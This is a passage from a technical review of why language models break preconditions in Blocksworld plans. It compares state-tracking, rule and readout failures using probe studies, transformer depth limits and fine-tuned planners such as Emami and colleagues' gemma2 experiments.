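Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to malformed and inapplicable actions, but they don't report how many there were of each. Their checker also rejected plans that missed the goal and plans that used an action's old name, which is a naming error rather than a precondition violation. In a separate comparison that used different problems for each set, the same model solved 30 percent of ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 35 percent of renamed ones. The drop on the matched tasks is better evidence, but it comes from one model and 40 problems.

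If most of the additional failures were violations, a rule failure and a state-tracking failure would be equally plausible explanations. A model that had relied on the everyday meaning of "unstack" would now have to take the action's effects from the text, and could get the rules wrong. Random strings also make the facts harder to keep apart, so the model could instead lose track of the state.

Newer models differ widely on PlanBench's renamed Blocksworld problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 33.3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 97.0 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, both without tools. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded each answer by comparing it with a reference plan. When La Malfa and colleagues repeated the grading of GPT-5.4's answers, its score varied by 6 points on this set and by 12 on another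 benchmark. GPT-5.4 averaged about 28 percent on their four PlanBench sets, while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77 percent. The amount of reasoning each model did or the grading may explain this gap better than any difference in planning ability.

### How failed plans fail

Coverage is the number of tasks solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 of the original tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues don't break these failures down by cause. Some plans may have violated preconditions or missed the goal, and on other tasks the model may have run out of tokens before it finished. The study gives a reasoning limit of 65,536 tokens. LAMA's longest Blocksworld plan had 1,194 steps, which would take about 56,000 tokens of reasoning at the 47 tokens per step that Gemini 3 Pro used on its towers. Even a model that made no mistakes could therefore come close to the limit on the largest tasks.

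Models that solve the same share of tasks can fail in different ways. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine earlier models on 93 tasks from five domains. OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking both solved 63.4 percent of the tasks, but 73.4 percent of the actions in o1's plans could be carried out, compared with 51.1 percent for Claude. Part of this gap may come from tasks where o1 wrongly concluded that no solution existed and wrote no plan, which left no inapplicable actions to count. Two Gemini models also returned no plan for some tasks because they reached their output limits.

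*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) measured when models made their first wrong move in four puzzles, including a version of Blocksworld. In all four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking and DeepSeek R1 made that move later, on average, than the corresponding models without thinking. However, the averages combine problems of every size and include only failed attempts. A model that solves the small problems fails only on large ones, where it can make more correct moves before a mistake. Its average would rise even if it were no more reliable at any given problem size.

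Lawsen's reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that output limits caused some of the reported failures. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, far too many to write out comfortably. When asked for a program that prints the moves, the models produced correct ones in under 5,000 tokens. This objection hardly applies to the blocks puzzles. Lawsen's own comparison shows that the length of their solutions grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, while the number of possible moves at each step grows with the square of the number of blocks.

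For the tower problems, the length of a failed plan gives some idea of what went wrong. Bohnet and colleagues list 45 of Gemini 3 Pro's 113 failures on their four Blocksworld sets, leaving out many of the larger problems. One of the sets, Grand Challenge, increases the height of the towers, the number of towers and the number of goal blocks together. Compared with the shortest correct plan, the listed failures were:

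| Problem set | Same length | Longer | Shorter | No plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High Towers | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grand Challenge | 5 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Harvest | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Interleaved Harvest | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The 22 attempts in the last two columns could not have reached the goal even if every action had been applicable. Some were far too short, such as a 16-step plan for a problem that needs 1,614 steps. Bohnet and colleagues attributed these to a limit on how much the model can compute before it answers, and found that failed attempts tended to use the most reasoning tokens.

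In the ten High Towers plans with exactly the right number of steps, the model most likely mistook which block comes next. A token limit doesn't explain these failures. If the model swaps two neighboring blocks, the plan keeps its length but moves the lower block while the upper one is still on it, which violates clear(x). Three of the shorter plans are missing just two steps, as they would be if the model had skipped one block, which would also make it try to move a covered block. Digging in the wrong tower could produce an executable plan that misses the goal, but its length would be right only by coincidence.

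These mistakes became more common in higher towers. Of the ten High Towers problems whose shortest plans have 301 to 665 steps, Gemini 3 Pro solved five. That would fit a constant rate of roughly one mistake in 700 steps. At that rate, it should have solved about three of the next ten, which need 687 to 995 steps, but it solved none. Three of those ten plans were cut far short, but most of the others were within two steps of the right length. A rule failure can't explain this pattern, since the rules are the same for every tower. The model may have lost track of the order of the blocks while tracing the tower, or traced it correctly and then copied a block's name wrongly into the plan. Its full reasoning might show which, but Google's interface returns only a summary.

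## Evidence that the tracked state goes wrong

Gemini 3 Pro's mistakes in tall towers look like the result of losing track of the state, but its plans don't show the block positions it was tracking. The state-tracking explanation is strongest where researchers have a record of the tracked state. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) had language models write down the state of a simulated world after every action, and compared each written state with the true one. In most of the failed runs they analyzed, the written state went badly wrong before the model chose its first inapplicable action.

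### A written state that fails first

The agent calls a language model three times at every step. The Planner reads the written state and chooses an action. The Updater then revises the written state based on the result, and a third call checks the action but can't change it. A simulator applies the real rules and keeps the true state.

Song and Cai built three worlds. In StatefulPuzzle the agent moves objects between rooms and containers, in GraphNav it passes through doors that depend on keys and switches, and in ToolDAG it calls software tools that need the outputs of earlier calls. They varied state size, the number of things the agent must track, and state dependency, the number of conditions that its actions depend on. In the main experiment, they combined sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 with four levels of dependency, and ran each combination 100 times with a limit of 40 steps.

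Claude Haiku 4.5 solved every StatefulPuzzle task of size 5, fewer at size 10 and none at size 20 or above. A constant error rate per tracked item can't explain the drop. The model succeeded in all 100 runs at size 5, so its true success rate there is unlikely to be below 97 percent. At the same error rate per item, it would still solve at least about 89 percent (0.97⁴) of puzzles with four times as many items. Each item must have become harder to track as the number of items grew, unless the larger puzzles were harder in some other way, such as needing more steps.

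Song and Cai compare this drop to water reaching its boiling point. They chose StatefulPuzzle for their main tests partly because success in a pilot fell sharply between neighboring levels of dependency, so some steepness was to be expected. The other two worlds also had a region of success and a region of failure, with the boundary between them in different places.

A finer scan put the tipping point at a state size of 9.8 for Llama 3 70B, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o-mini. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models reach the tipping point at larger state sizes, but GPT-4o-mini reached it at a larger size than the bigger GPT-4o. These are all small or old models. The best models in the competition-sized tests tracked far more blocks, so these values are not a general limit.

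To find out what fails first, Song and Cai compared two moments in each failed run. The action fails at the first inapplicable action, which is the first violation. The state fails at the first step t for which

(ρₜ + ρₜ₋₁ + … + ρₜ₋ₕ₊₁) / h < 1/2,

where ρₜ is the agreement between the written and true states at step t, and h is the number of steps in the averaging window. The last two columns below give the average agreement three steps before the inapplicable action and at that action.

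| World | Model | Runs | State first | Same step | Action first | Three steps before | At the action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StatefulPuzzle | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 | 78% | 22% | 0% | 84% | 39% |
| StatefulPuzzle | GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 75% | 24% | 1% | 88% | 44% |
| GraphNav | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 | 72% | 25% | 3% | 81% | 41% |
| GraphNav | GPT-4o-mini | 61 | 71% | 26% | 3% | 86% | 46% |
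| ToolDAG | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88 | 76% | 22% | 2% | 79% | 37% |
| ToolDAG | GPT-4o-mini | 73 | 73% | 25% | 2% | 84% | 42% |

The median gap between the two failures was two steps in every row. The action almost never failed first, which on its face is strong evidence for state-tracking failure.

However, the ordering covers only runs in which both failures occurred. A readout failure would lead the agent to choose an inapplicable action while its written state stayed mostly correct. Such a run has no state failure, so the ordering excludes it.

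The agreement scores are some evidence that there were such runs. A median gap of two steps means that in at least half of the counted runs, agreement had fallen below 50 percent two steps before the inapplicable action. Yet for GPT-4o-mini on StatefulPuzzle, average agreement at that point was 73 percent. The other runs would have to average at least 96 percent, and with a window of two or more steps, the figures are compatible only if some states recovered. A simpler explanation is that the agreement scores include runs whose state never failed by this measure.

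Song and Cai also don't report whether the written state was wrong about the fact that made the action inapplicable. Their Planner gets its information about the world from the written state, so errors there are bound to affect its actions. A model that writes a whole plan at once has no written state to refer to and has to compute the state inside the network.

### How a transformer combines swaps

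In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) used a much simpler problem to study how language models track state. The model reads a sequence of rearrangements of a few objects and predicts their order after each one. The researchers chose this problem because many other tracking tasks can be translated into rearrangements of five or more objects.

Here is a short sequence with three objects, worked one swap at a time:

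| Swap | Order afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| start | A B C |
| positions 1 and 2 | B A C |
| positions 2 and 3 | B C A |
| positions 1 and 3 | A C B |
| positions 1 and 2 | C A B |

A network that applied one swap per layer would need as many layers as there are swaps. A network can use fewer layers by combining swaps before it applies them. The first two swaps together move the first object to the end, and so do the last two. Doing this twice turns A B C into B C A and then C A B, the same answer in two rounds instead of four. Each further round doubles the number of swaps covered, so seven rounds are enough for 100.

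Li, Guo and Andreas fine-tuned small GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. They then trained probes on the activations and copied activations between runs to see which earlier steps each layer still depended on. They found no sign of step-by-step simulation. Some models had learned the doubling method above, which they call the associative algorithm. In these models, the earlier layers held combined moves covering longer and longer stretches of the sequence, and the full state appeared only once a stretch reached back to the start.

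As a shortcut, other models first computed parity in their early layers, which is whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. Parity is easy to compute because the order of the swaps doesn't matter, and it rules out half the possible arrangements. For example, an even number of swaps can turn A B C only into A B C, B C A or C A B. The models then used a version of the doubling method to choose among the remaining arrangements.

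Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to roughly the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. The accuracy of the models that used parity generally dropped at shorter lengths. These models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong. In the example, such a model might answer B C A instead of C A B, but it would be less likely to answer B A C. Which algorithm a model learned depended partly on chance, since changing only the order of the training examples could switch it from one to the other.

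Blocksworld has its own version of parity, because actions alternately fill and empty the hand, so a hand that starts empty is empty after every even number of steps. A model could correctly track whether the hand is empty while losing track of which blocks are covered. Its first violations would then involve `clear`, `on` or `ontable`, and rarely `handempty`. Gemini 3 Pro's failed tower plans of exactly the right length probably take the right number of blocks in the wrong order, which would fit this pattern. Plan 2 from the three-block problem does not fit it, because the hand picks up A while holding C.

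### What one pass can track

The doubling method needs more layers as the sequence grows, but a trained transformer has a fixed number. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting limit in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A transformer of fixed depth that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits for these problems have a fixed number of layers regardless of input length, and their gates can take a majority vote over many inputs. A second class, NC¹, allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length but limits each gate to two inputs.

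Tracking arbitrary swaps of five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, which is widely believed but unproved, no fixed-depth transformer can solve it in one pass for sequences of every length. This is hard for transformers because attention gathers information from the whole sequence at once and can't fully respect the order of the updates. Li, Guo and Andreas show that a fixed number of layers is enough to track three objects.

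According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), widening the network would remove the limit only if the width grew faster than any polynomial in the input length, whereas slowly growing depth probably does add power. Merrill and colleagues tested a hybrid that combines attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running state from one token to the next. The hybrid's accuracy stayed nearly perfect as the number of updates grew, while an ordinary transformer's fell quickly. However, *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that two common recurrent designs, S4 and S6, face the same limit as transformers.

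Writing intermediate states as text lifts the limit without changing the network. After a model writes a token, it takes that token as input and runs through all its layers again. In the swap problem, it can write "B A C" after the first swap, so the next pass only has to apply one swap to the written order. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. For swaps of five objects, it is enough for the number of tokens to grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, but not in proportion to its logarithm. In their experiments, even shallow transformers learned to combine permutations when they wrote out the steps.

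This is one plausible reason why models that reason at length do so much better at planning, and it explains why researchers train planners on written-out states. But the theorem proves only that suitable parameters exist, and a model may still write a wrong state. GPT-4 solved only eight more Blocksworld problems when it had to write the state after every step. The one-pass limit probably wasn't its main difficulty, because the shortest solutions to those problems had at most 16 steps, which four rounds of doubling can cover.

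### States assembled on demand

Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models specifically to report the state after every rearrangement, but a general-purpose model reading ordinary sentences may not build a state until it is asked about one. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to put objects in, remove them or move them between boxes. The models then had to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

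Tang and colleagues trained two sets of probes on the activations at the last word before the answer. One set predicted which box each object was in, and the other predicted only whether an object was in the queried box. In CodeLlama-13B, the first set was right less than 30 percent of the time for objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 12 percent. The second was right almost 90 percent of the time, where chance was 50 percent. Earlier states of the queried box also didn't appear in earlier layers, where they would appear if the model applied the instructions one by one. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts from all over the text in parallel, once the queried box has been specified.

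This works well for adding objects, but removal is fragile. The models mark an object as removed without properly tying the mark to a box, which makes the object less likely to appear in any answer. The original test didn't expose this because each object appeared in only one box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote new tests in which the mark would be expected to mislead the models. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

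| Test | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Same object in two boxes | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Object put back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

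Erasing the mark from the activations restored the missing object in most failures of the first two kinds, which supports the diagnosis. The first test has no counterpart in an executable plan, since nobody can remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it. The third is more relevant to Blocksworld, where the same fact may become true, false and true again. Take the three-block problem and this sequence:

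unstack(C, A), put-down(C), pick-up(B), stack(B, A), pick-up(A)

The first step makes A clear and the fourth covers it again, so the last step violates the precondition `clear(A)`. A model that recorded the clearing of A but not the order of the two events could easily write that last step. Llama 3.1 70B almost never made the corresponding mistake with boxes, so this weakness may be limited to smaller models.

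*Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Raman and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-2, Pythia and TinyStories models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Size also mattered on its simpler box task, where larger GPT-2 models did better. More boxes and more moves made the task harder. A second task used randomly generated automata, abstract machines that change state when they receive an action. Accuracy fell as the number of states grew but generally rose with the number of transitions in the prompt.

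The prompt named the new state after every action, as in "Take action M, go to state b", so the model didn't need to track anything. It had to know where the next action led from that state, and a longer history helped because it was more likely to contain that transition already. The researchers concluded that the models were probably matching patterns. When the researchers altered activations, they found that information about the action didn't reliably reach the final token. The automaton results are therefore better evidence about how models learn and apply rules than about whether they lose track of a state.

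### Facts that the model leaves out

If a model assembles only the facts it needs at the moment, it may leave out one that matters later. Li, Cao and Cheung looked for this in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (2024), using a planning task in which an agent moves along a row of containers and rearranges objects to match a target. The agent can take an object only from the container beside it and put down only an object it is holding.

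They distinguished several versions of the state that a model might represent. The most general version contains everything needed to predict the effects of any action. A narrower one contains only what determines how useful each action is for reaching the goal, and the narrowest contains only what determines the best next action. They designed the task so that these versions contain different facts. In Othello, by contrast, the legal moves reveal most of the board, so a successful probe can't show whether a network represents the whole board or only what it needs for its next move.

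Probes at the point where the model was about to write an action recovered the goal-related facts much better than the full layout. Fine-tuning strengthened this tendency. It also raised the rate at which Llama 2 13B reached the target from 3 to 88 percent, and the share of its predictions that obeyed the constraints from 62 to 97 percent. The fine-tuned model therefore broke few constraints even though it left out most of the world. The goal-related facts included what the agent was holding and which objects were within reach, which are the preconditions of taking and putting.

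Trouble could arise when an action matters later for a reason that isn't relevant yet. Suppose a model in the three-block problem writes:

unstack(C, A), stack(C, B), pick-up(A), stack(A, B)

The first three steps are applicable. Stacking C on B frees the hand to pick up A, but it also makes `clear(B)` false. If the model represents only the facts that matter for picking up A, it may omit that change and then generate a fourth step that stacks A on B, which is covered by C.

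A fact missing from one activation can still be elsewhere in the network, though. Li, Cao and Cheung could recover the objects' locations almost perfectly from the activations at the objects' own names, even when the activation used to choose the next action contained little information about those locations. The plan's text also still contains stack(C, B) when the model reaches the fourth step, so attention could retrieve it. This is a state-tracking failure only if the model also fails to retrieve the fact when it becomes relevant.

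### From swaps and boxes to Blocksworld

Each Blocksworld action changes four or five facts, whereas moving an object between boxes changes only its location, and the sentence describing the move names the object and both boxes. The instruction "stack C on B" gives C's new position but doesn't mention that B is no longer clear or that the hand is now empty. A model could therefore update C's position correctly and miss one of the other changes. The box experiments can't detect such partial updates and may make tracking look easier than it is.

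The swap experiments, by contrast, overstate how hard it is to track state in Blocksworld. "Swap positions 1 and 2" moves different objects depending on the current order, so the model must combine all the earlier swaps to know what the next one does. A Blocksworld action names its blocks and always adds and deletes the same facts. A model can therefore check each precondition by looking up the last action that affected it, as the single-layer network built by Núñez-Molina and colleagues does, without combining all the earlier actions. This is why the theoretical limit for five objects doesn't explain violations in ordinary Blocksworld plans. It would matter if plans could contain instructions such as "swap whatever is on top of the first two towers".

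A network can still fail at a task it could in principle do. Núñez-Molina and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers from scratch to judge whether each action in a sequence was applicable, in an eight-block version of Blocksworld. The training sequences had up to 50 actions and the test sequences up to 200. A sequence counted as correct only if the network judged every action correctly.

| Network | Training sequences | Longer test set |
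| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary attention, fixed position codes | 99.4% | 23.7% |
| Ordinary attention, rotary position codes | 99.8% | 36.3% |
| Attention that favors the latest match | 100% | 99.8% |

About a quarter of the test sequences were no longer than those in training, so the first network's score is roughly what it would get by judging those correctly and failing on nearly all the longer ones.

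The researchers then tested whether the networks had learned the correct rules. They added special actions that were applicable only when a given fact was true, and used the network's predictions of whether these actions were applicable to reconstruct the state after each step. From the changes between states, they worked out the preconditions and effects of every action. With the short training sequences, a classical planner using the resulting rules solved every test problem, even when the rules came from the two networks with ordinary attention. With the long sequences, the planner solved none using the rules from those two networks.

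These networks had learned the rules correctly but still lost track of the state, which is the clearest case of a pure state-tracking failure in Blocksworld. The two that failed probably did so because they mark each action with its position in the sequence and weren't trained on positions much beyond 50. The third network, which didn't fail, has no position codes. Large language models wouldn't have this problem with a 60-step plan, because they train on far longer texts.

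## A fine-tuned planner that separates valid from invalid actions internally

Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained their networks to judge applicability, so the output showed which actions each network accepted. But a planner outputs only the actions it chooses, and most of those are applicable, so its plans reveal little about how it treats inapplicable ones. Emami and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write plans, then examined its token probabilities and activations for every action it could have written at a given step.

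Linear probes separated applicable from inapplicable actions almost perfectly, even in models whose probabilities did not. Emami and colleagues link this gap to earlier evidence that language models "know more than they say". If the same gap were present when models produce invalid plans, the precondition violations would be readout failures, in which the model encodes that an action is inapplicable but outputs it anyway.

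### Three sets of training plans

The base model was gemma2-9b-instruct, an open model from Google with about nine billion parameters. The Blocksworld problems had three to five blocks. The second domain was a simplified Logistics with one airplane, two cities, three or four packages and no trucks. Each training text contained a goal, a starting state and a list of actions, but not the rules. Every action in the examples was applicable. The model could therefore learn the preconditions only from these examples or from its original training.

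The plans came from three sources:

- **Random walks** take two to five applicable actions at random, and the state they end in becomes the goal.
- **Random walks without cycles** (called random walk++ in the study) exclude any action that leads back to a state the walk has already visited.
- **Optimal plans** come from the classical planner Fast Downward. The name is slightly loose, because its heuristic search doesn't always find the shortest plan.

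In the three-block problem, where C starts on A and the goal is to have A on B, all three kinds of plan could begin with unstack(C, A). A random walk may then put C back on A. A walk without cycles can't do that, and the optimal plan puts C on the table.

Emami and colleagues used the same number of plans from each source, 21,851 for Blocksworld, but the sources differed in how many goals they covered. Before they trimmed the sets to that size, each kind of random walk had 1,013 different goals and the optimal plans had 500. There are 1,013 possible states with three, four or five blocks (22, 125 and 866), so each kind of walk had ended in every possible state.

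Those states allow only 2,404 combinations of a state and an applicable action. 21,851 random walks averaging 3.5 steps would include each combination about 30 times. A test problem of the same size can be new only in its pairing of start and goal. The model still has to determine the current state, but it could have memorized which actions are applicable there instead of learning a general rule.

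On 166 test problems of this size, between 97 and 100 percent of the ordinary fine-tuned models' plans were executable, and the same share reached the goal.

### Testing every possible next action

Emami and colleagues cut each generated plan at a random step and created a separate text for each conceivable next action by appending it to the cut plan. In the three-block problem, a cut after unstack(C, A) gives 18 texts. Three end in an applicable action: put-down(C), stack(C, A) or stack(C, B). The other 15 include pick-up(A), the violation in plan 2. For each text, they averaged the model's activations and the token log probabilities over the appended action, from its opening bracket to its closing one.

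They trained separate probes on each layer, some to predict whether an action was applicable and others to predict single facts such as on(C, B). The test for token probabilities was stricter, because a plan counted as a success only if every applicable action had a higher average log probability than every inapplicable one.

Many of the cuts leave little state to track. If the model's plans are as short as the random walks it trained on, 32 percent of the cuts fall before the first action, where the current state is the one in the prompt, and the text before a cut contains only 1.25 actions on average.

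The probes also read the activations too late to show how the model chooses an action. A language model reads from left to right, so its activation at the opening bracket is identical in all 18 texts. That activation determines which action name the model would write next, but it can't help a probe tell the 18 actions apart. The probe's success must come from the action's name, its blocks and the closing bracket. After unstack(C, A), for example, the model might detect that picking up is impossible only once "pick-up" is in the text. The probes therefore measure whether the model recognizes an inapplicable action once it is written, not whether it has the information in time to avoid it.

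### Strong probes for actions, weak ones for positions

The probes for applicability reached F1 scores of about 1.0 by the middle layers in both domains, regardless of which training plans the model had seen. Scores for single facts varied. In Blocksworld, probes detected an empty hand almost perfectly but detected on(x, y) poorly. In Logistics, they did worst at identifying a package's location.

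These results seem to conflict. The action unstack(C, A) is applicable only if C is on A, so identifying it as applicable would seem to require representing where C is.

The applicability probes may rely on shallow cues. After unstack(C, A), the hand holds C, and A and B are clear. A probe could find all three applicable actions by checking whether the appended action puts down or stacks the block that the previous action lifted. The near-perfect score for an empty hand is even less informative, because a probe can get the answer from the appended action's name alone.

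Such cues can't reliably separate valid from invalid actions when the hand is empty. Suppose a probe detects only whether the hand is empty, whether the block to be lifted is clear and whether that block is on the table. In the starting state of the three-block problem, it would accept pick-up(B), unstack(C, A) and unstack(C, B). Two of these are applicable, which gives an F1 score of 0.8. A probe that also detected whether the lower block is covered would reject unstack(C, B), because B is clear. But with all five blocks in one tower, even that probe would accept four ways to unstack the top block. Only one is correct, so it would score 0.4. The actual scores were near 1.0, so the activations must contain something close to on(x, y), at least when the action names both blocks.

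A more likely explanation is that the network retrieves a block's position when an action makes it relevant. Tang and colleagues found something similar with boxes, where the model retrieved a box's contents only after the question named that box. The tokens of unstack(C, A) name both blocks, so whether C is on A is relevant to that action. It is not relevant in a text that ends in pick-up(B), yet the probe for on(C, A) is applied there too. Emami and colleagues could test this explanation by training a probe for on(x, y) only on texts whose last action names x and y.

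The probes for single facts also seem to have had far less training data. For applicability, 166 plans with 18 to 50 possible actions each give about 3,000 to 8,300 examples. A probe for a single fact apparently had one example per plan, and 80 percent of those were used for training. Any particular on(x, y) is true in only about 13 percent of the possible five-block states, so a probe would have had roughly 20 positive examples for learning a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Emami and colleagues suggest that the balance of true and false examples may explain the uneven scores. With so few examples, a low score is weak evidence that the network doesn't encode the fact.

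It is also unclear how much the fine-tuning contributed. Emami and colleagues report no probe scores for gemma2-9b-instruct before they fine-tuned it, and a model trained on a lot of text about stacking blocks might already separate many of the valid actions from the invalid ones.

### What the token probabilities measure

The probabilities depended heavily on the training plans. The table shows the share of test plans in which every applicable action ranked above every inapplicable one.

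| Domain | States written out | Random walks | Walks without cycles | Optimal plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | no | 80% | 36% | 9% |
| Blocksworld | yes | 83% | 20% | 19% |
| Logistics | no | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Logistics | yes | 79% | 27% | 4% |

A model with a low score can still satisfy preconditions. The model with the worst score in Blocksworld, 9 percent, wrote executable plans essentially every time. All the models gave nearly all the probability to a single action, so the ranking mostly compares actions they would almost never write.

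A model trained successfully on optimal plans should get a low score. After unstack(C, A), its training plans continue with put-down(C). Stacking C on B at that point is applicable but useless, and picking up A is impossible. Neither appears there in an optimal plan, so a perfect predictor of optimal plans would give both a probability of zero. Training therefore doesn't teach the model to rank the applicable action above the impossible one, even if the model represents the difference. Its 9 percent may come largely from states with only one applicable action, such as a single tower and an empty hand, where it only has to rank its own choice first.

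Walks without cycles create a similar problem. Every Blocksworld action has an opposite that undoes it and is always applicable immediately afterwards. A walk without cycles never takes that opposite action next, because it would return to the previous state. The model therefore has to rank the opposite action above every impossible one, even though it never came next in training. This problem doesn't arise when the cut falls before the first action, which happens for 32 percent of plans if these walks also have two to five steps. The scores of 36 and 33 percent are close to that figure. This could be a coincidence, but Emami and colleagues also suspect that the excluded actions explain the gap between the two kinds of walk.

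The probe and the model's probabilities measure different things, because the probe was trained to predict whether an action is applicable, while the model was trained to predict which action comes next in a certain kind of plan. When the training plans contained a wide variety of applicable actions, the probabilities separated them from the inapplicable ones fairly well. One can reasonably say that the model encodes more about applicability than its probabilities reflect, but this gap alone doesn't show that the model fails to use that information when it writes a plan.

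The same problem arises in chess. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, point out that training on good games doesn't teach a model to distinguish illegal moves from legal but bad ones. They trained small models on chess games and had each one play an opponent that chose legal moves to provoke an illegal reply. A model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in about 39 percent of games that began with openings from its training data, and in 86 percent of games that began with 60 random legal moves.

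Training on random games did not solve this. The model trained on ten million of them made an illegal move in 97 percent of games against the same opponent. Against an opponent that moved at random, it did so in 67 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the model trained on human games. The model trained on human games tends to lead play into positions like those in its training data, which makes it look more reliable than it is.

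Training on random data helped much more in a navigation task. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to write turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. A model trained on shortest routes and one trained on random walks both proposed a legal next turn almost every time, and probes recovered the current intersection in 91 and 99 percent of cases, respectively. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of the turns with random legal ones, only 8 percent of the shortest-route model's routes remained valid, compared with all of the random-walk model's.

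The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the random-walk model was much larger and trained on 91 million routes instead of 2.9 million. But a third model, just as large and trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, had only 3 percent of its routes stay valid under the same detours. Model size and the amount of training data alone therefore probably don't explain the difference. Even the random-walk model treated different routes to the same place as equivalent only about half the time, so its map was still inconsistent.

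In both studies, a model can follow the rules in familiar situations but break them elsewhere. An equivalent test for the planner trained on optimal plans would insert an applicable but useless action and check whether the planner's next actions are still applicable. The planner's poor ranking of such useless actions doesn't show whether it would pass this test.

### Writing out the states

Emami and colleagues also trained versions of each model to write the full state after every action. This made no significant difference to the applicability probes and had mixed effects on the probabilities. In Blocksworld, the ranking score rose from 9 to 19 percent for the model trained on optimal plans but fell from 36 to 20 percent for the one trained on walks without cycles.

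It often made the plans worse:

| Domain | Training plans | Executable | Reached the goal | Contained a wrong state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | random walks | 82% | 75% | 15% |
| Blocksworld | walks without cycles | 98% | 98% | 0% |
| Blocksworld | optimal plans | 95% | 92% | 3% |
| Logistics | random walks | 97% | 5% | 3% |
| Logistics | walks without cycles | 63% | 2% | 29% |
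| Logistics | optimal plans | 100% | 98% | 1% |

Writing the states makes the training texts much longer, and Emami and colleagues think these models needed more examples. When they added random-walk plans they had left out earlier, the average share of plans reaching the goal rose to 97 percent, so the low scores aren't evidence that written states are harmful in general.

They do show violations alongside the states a model wrote, which is rare. In Logistics, the model trained on walks without cycles broke a precondition in 37 percent of its plans and wrote a wrong state in 29 percent. Even if every plan with a wrong state also broke a precondition, at least 8 percent of all plans, or at least a fifth of the violating ones, broke a precondition although every state in them was correct.

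A wrong precondition or a readout failure could produce such a plan, but an error in the written state could not. The results varied widely between training runs, so the exact share means little. Still, they differ from the results of Song and Cai's experiments, where the written state almost always went wrong first or at the same step. The other violations in this model may well have followed from wrong states, though the totals don't show which error came first.

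### More blocks than in training

Problems with more blocks are a better test of whether a model has learned general rules, since it can't have memorized their states. Emami and colleagues gave the models 261 PlanBench problems with six to ten blocks. They left out the versions that write states, because their much longer outputs would have confused the comparison. The table gives percentages, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

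| Training plans | Measure | 6 blocks | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random walks | executable | 72 ± 11 | 60 ± 19 | 55 ± 17 | 51 ± 21 | 58 ± 14 |
| Random walks | reached the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walks without cycles | executable | 53 ± 4 | 30 ± 2 | 14 ± 6 | 16 ± 5 | 4 ± 1 |
| Walks without cycles | reached the goal | 53 ± 5 | 28 ± 4 | 6 ± 6 | 2 ± 3 | 0 |
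| Optimal plans | executable | 64 ± 26 | 40 ± 20 | 23 ± 20 | 16 ± 8 | 10 ± 8 |
| Optimal plans | reached the goal | 59 ± 27 | 31 ± 17 | 14 ± 14 | 6 ± 5 | 6 ± 6 |

The models trained on random walks produced executable plans most often but never reached a goal. Their training plans had at most five steps, and most of these problems probably need more. If the models stopped after about five steps, they would rarely reach the goal but would have fewer chances to break a precondition. At a violation rate of 6.4 percent per step, 72 percent of five-step plans would be executable, but only 52 percent of ten-step plans. Plan length alone could therefore explain the gap between 72 and 53 percent at six blocks.

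On six-block problems, the other two kinds of model usually reached the goal when their plan was executable, and most of their failures contained a violation. Emami and colleagues conclude that training on walks without cycles makes a planner more robust than training on ordinary walks, which is true of reaching goals. But models trained on optimal plans did slightly better on average than those trained on walks without cycles, so wide coverage of states was not essential. The optimal-plan models' results varied so much between runs that the ranking of the two is uncertain.

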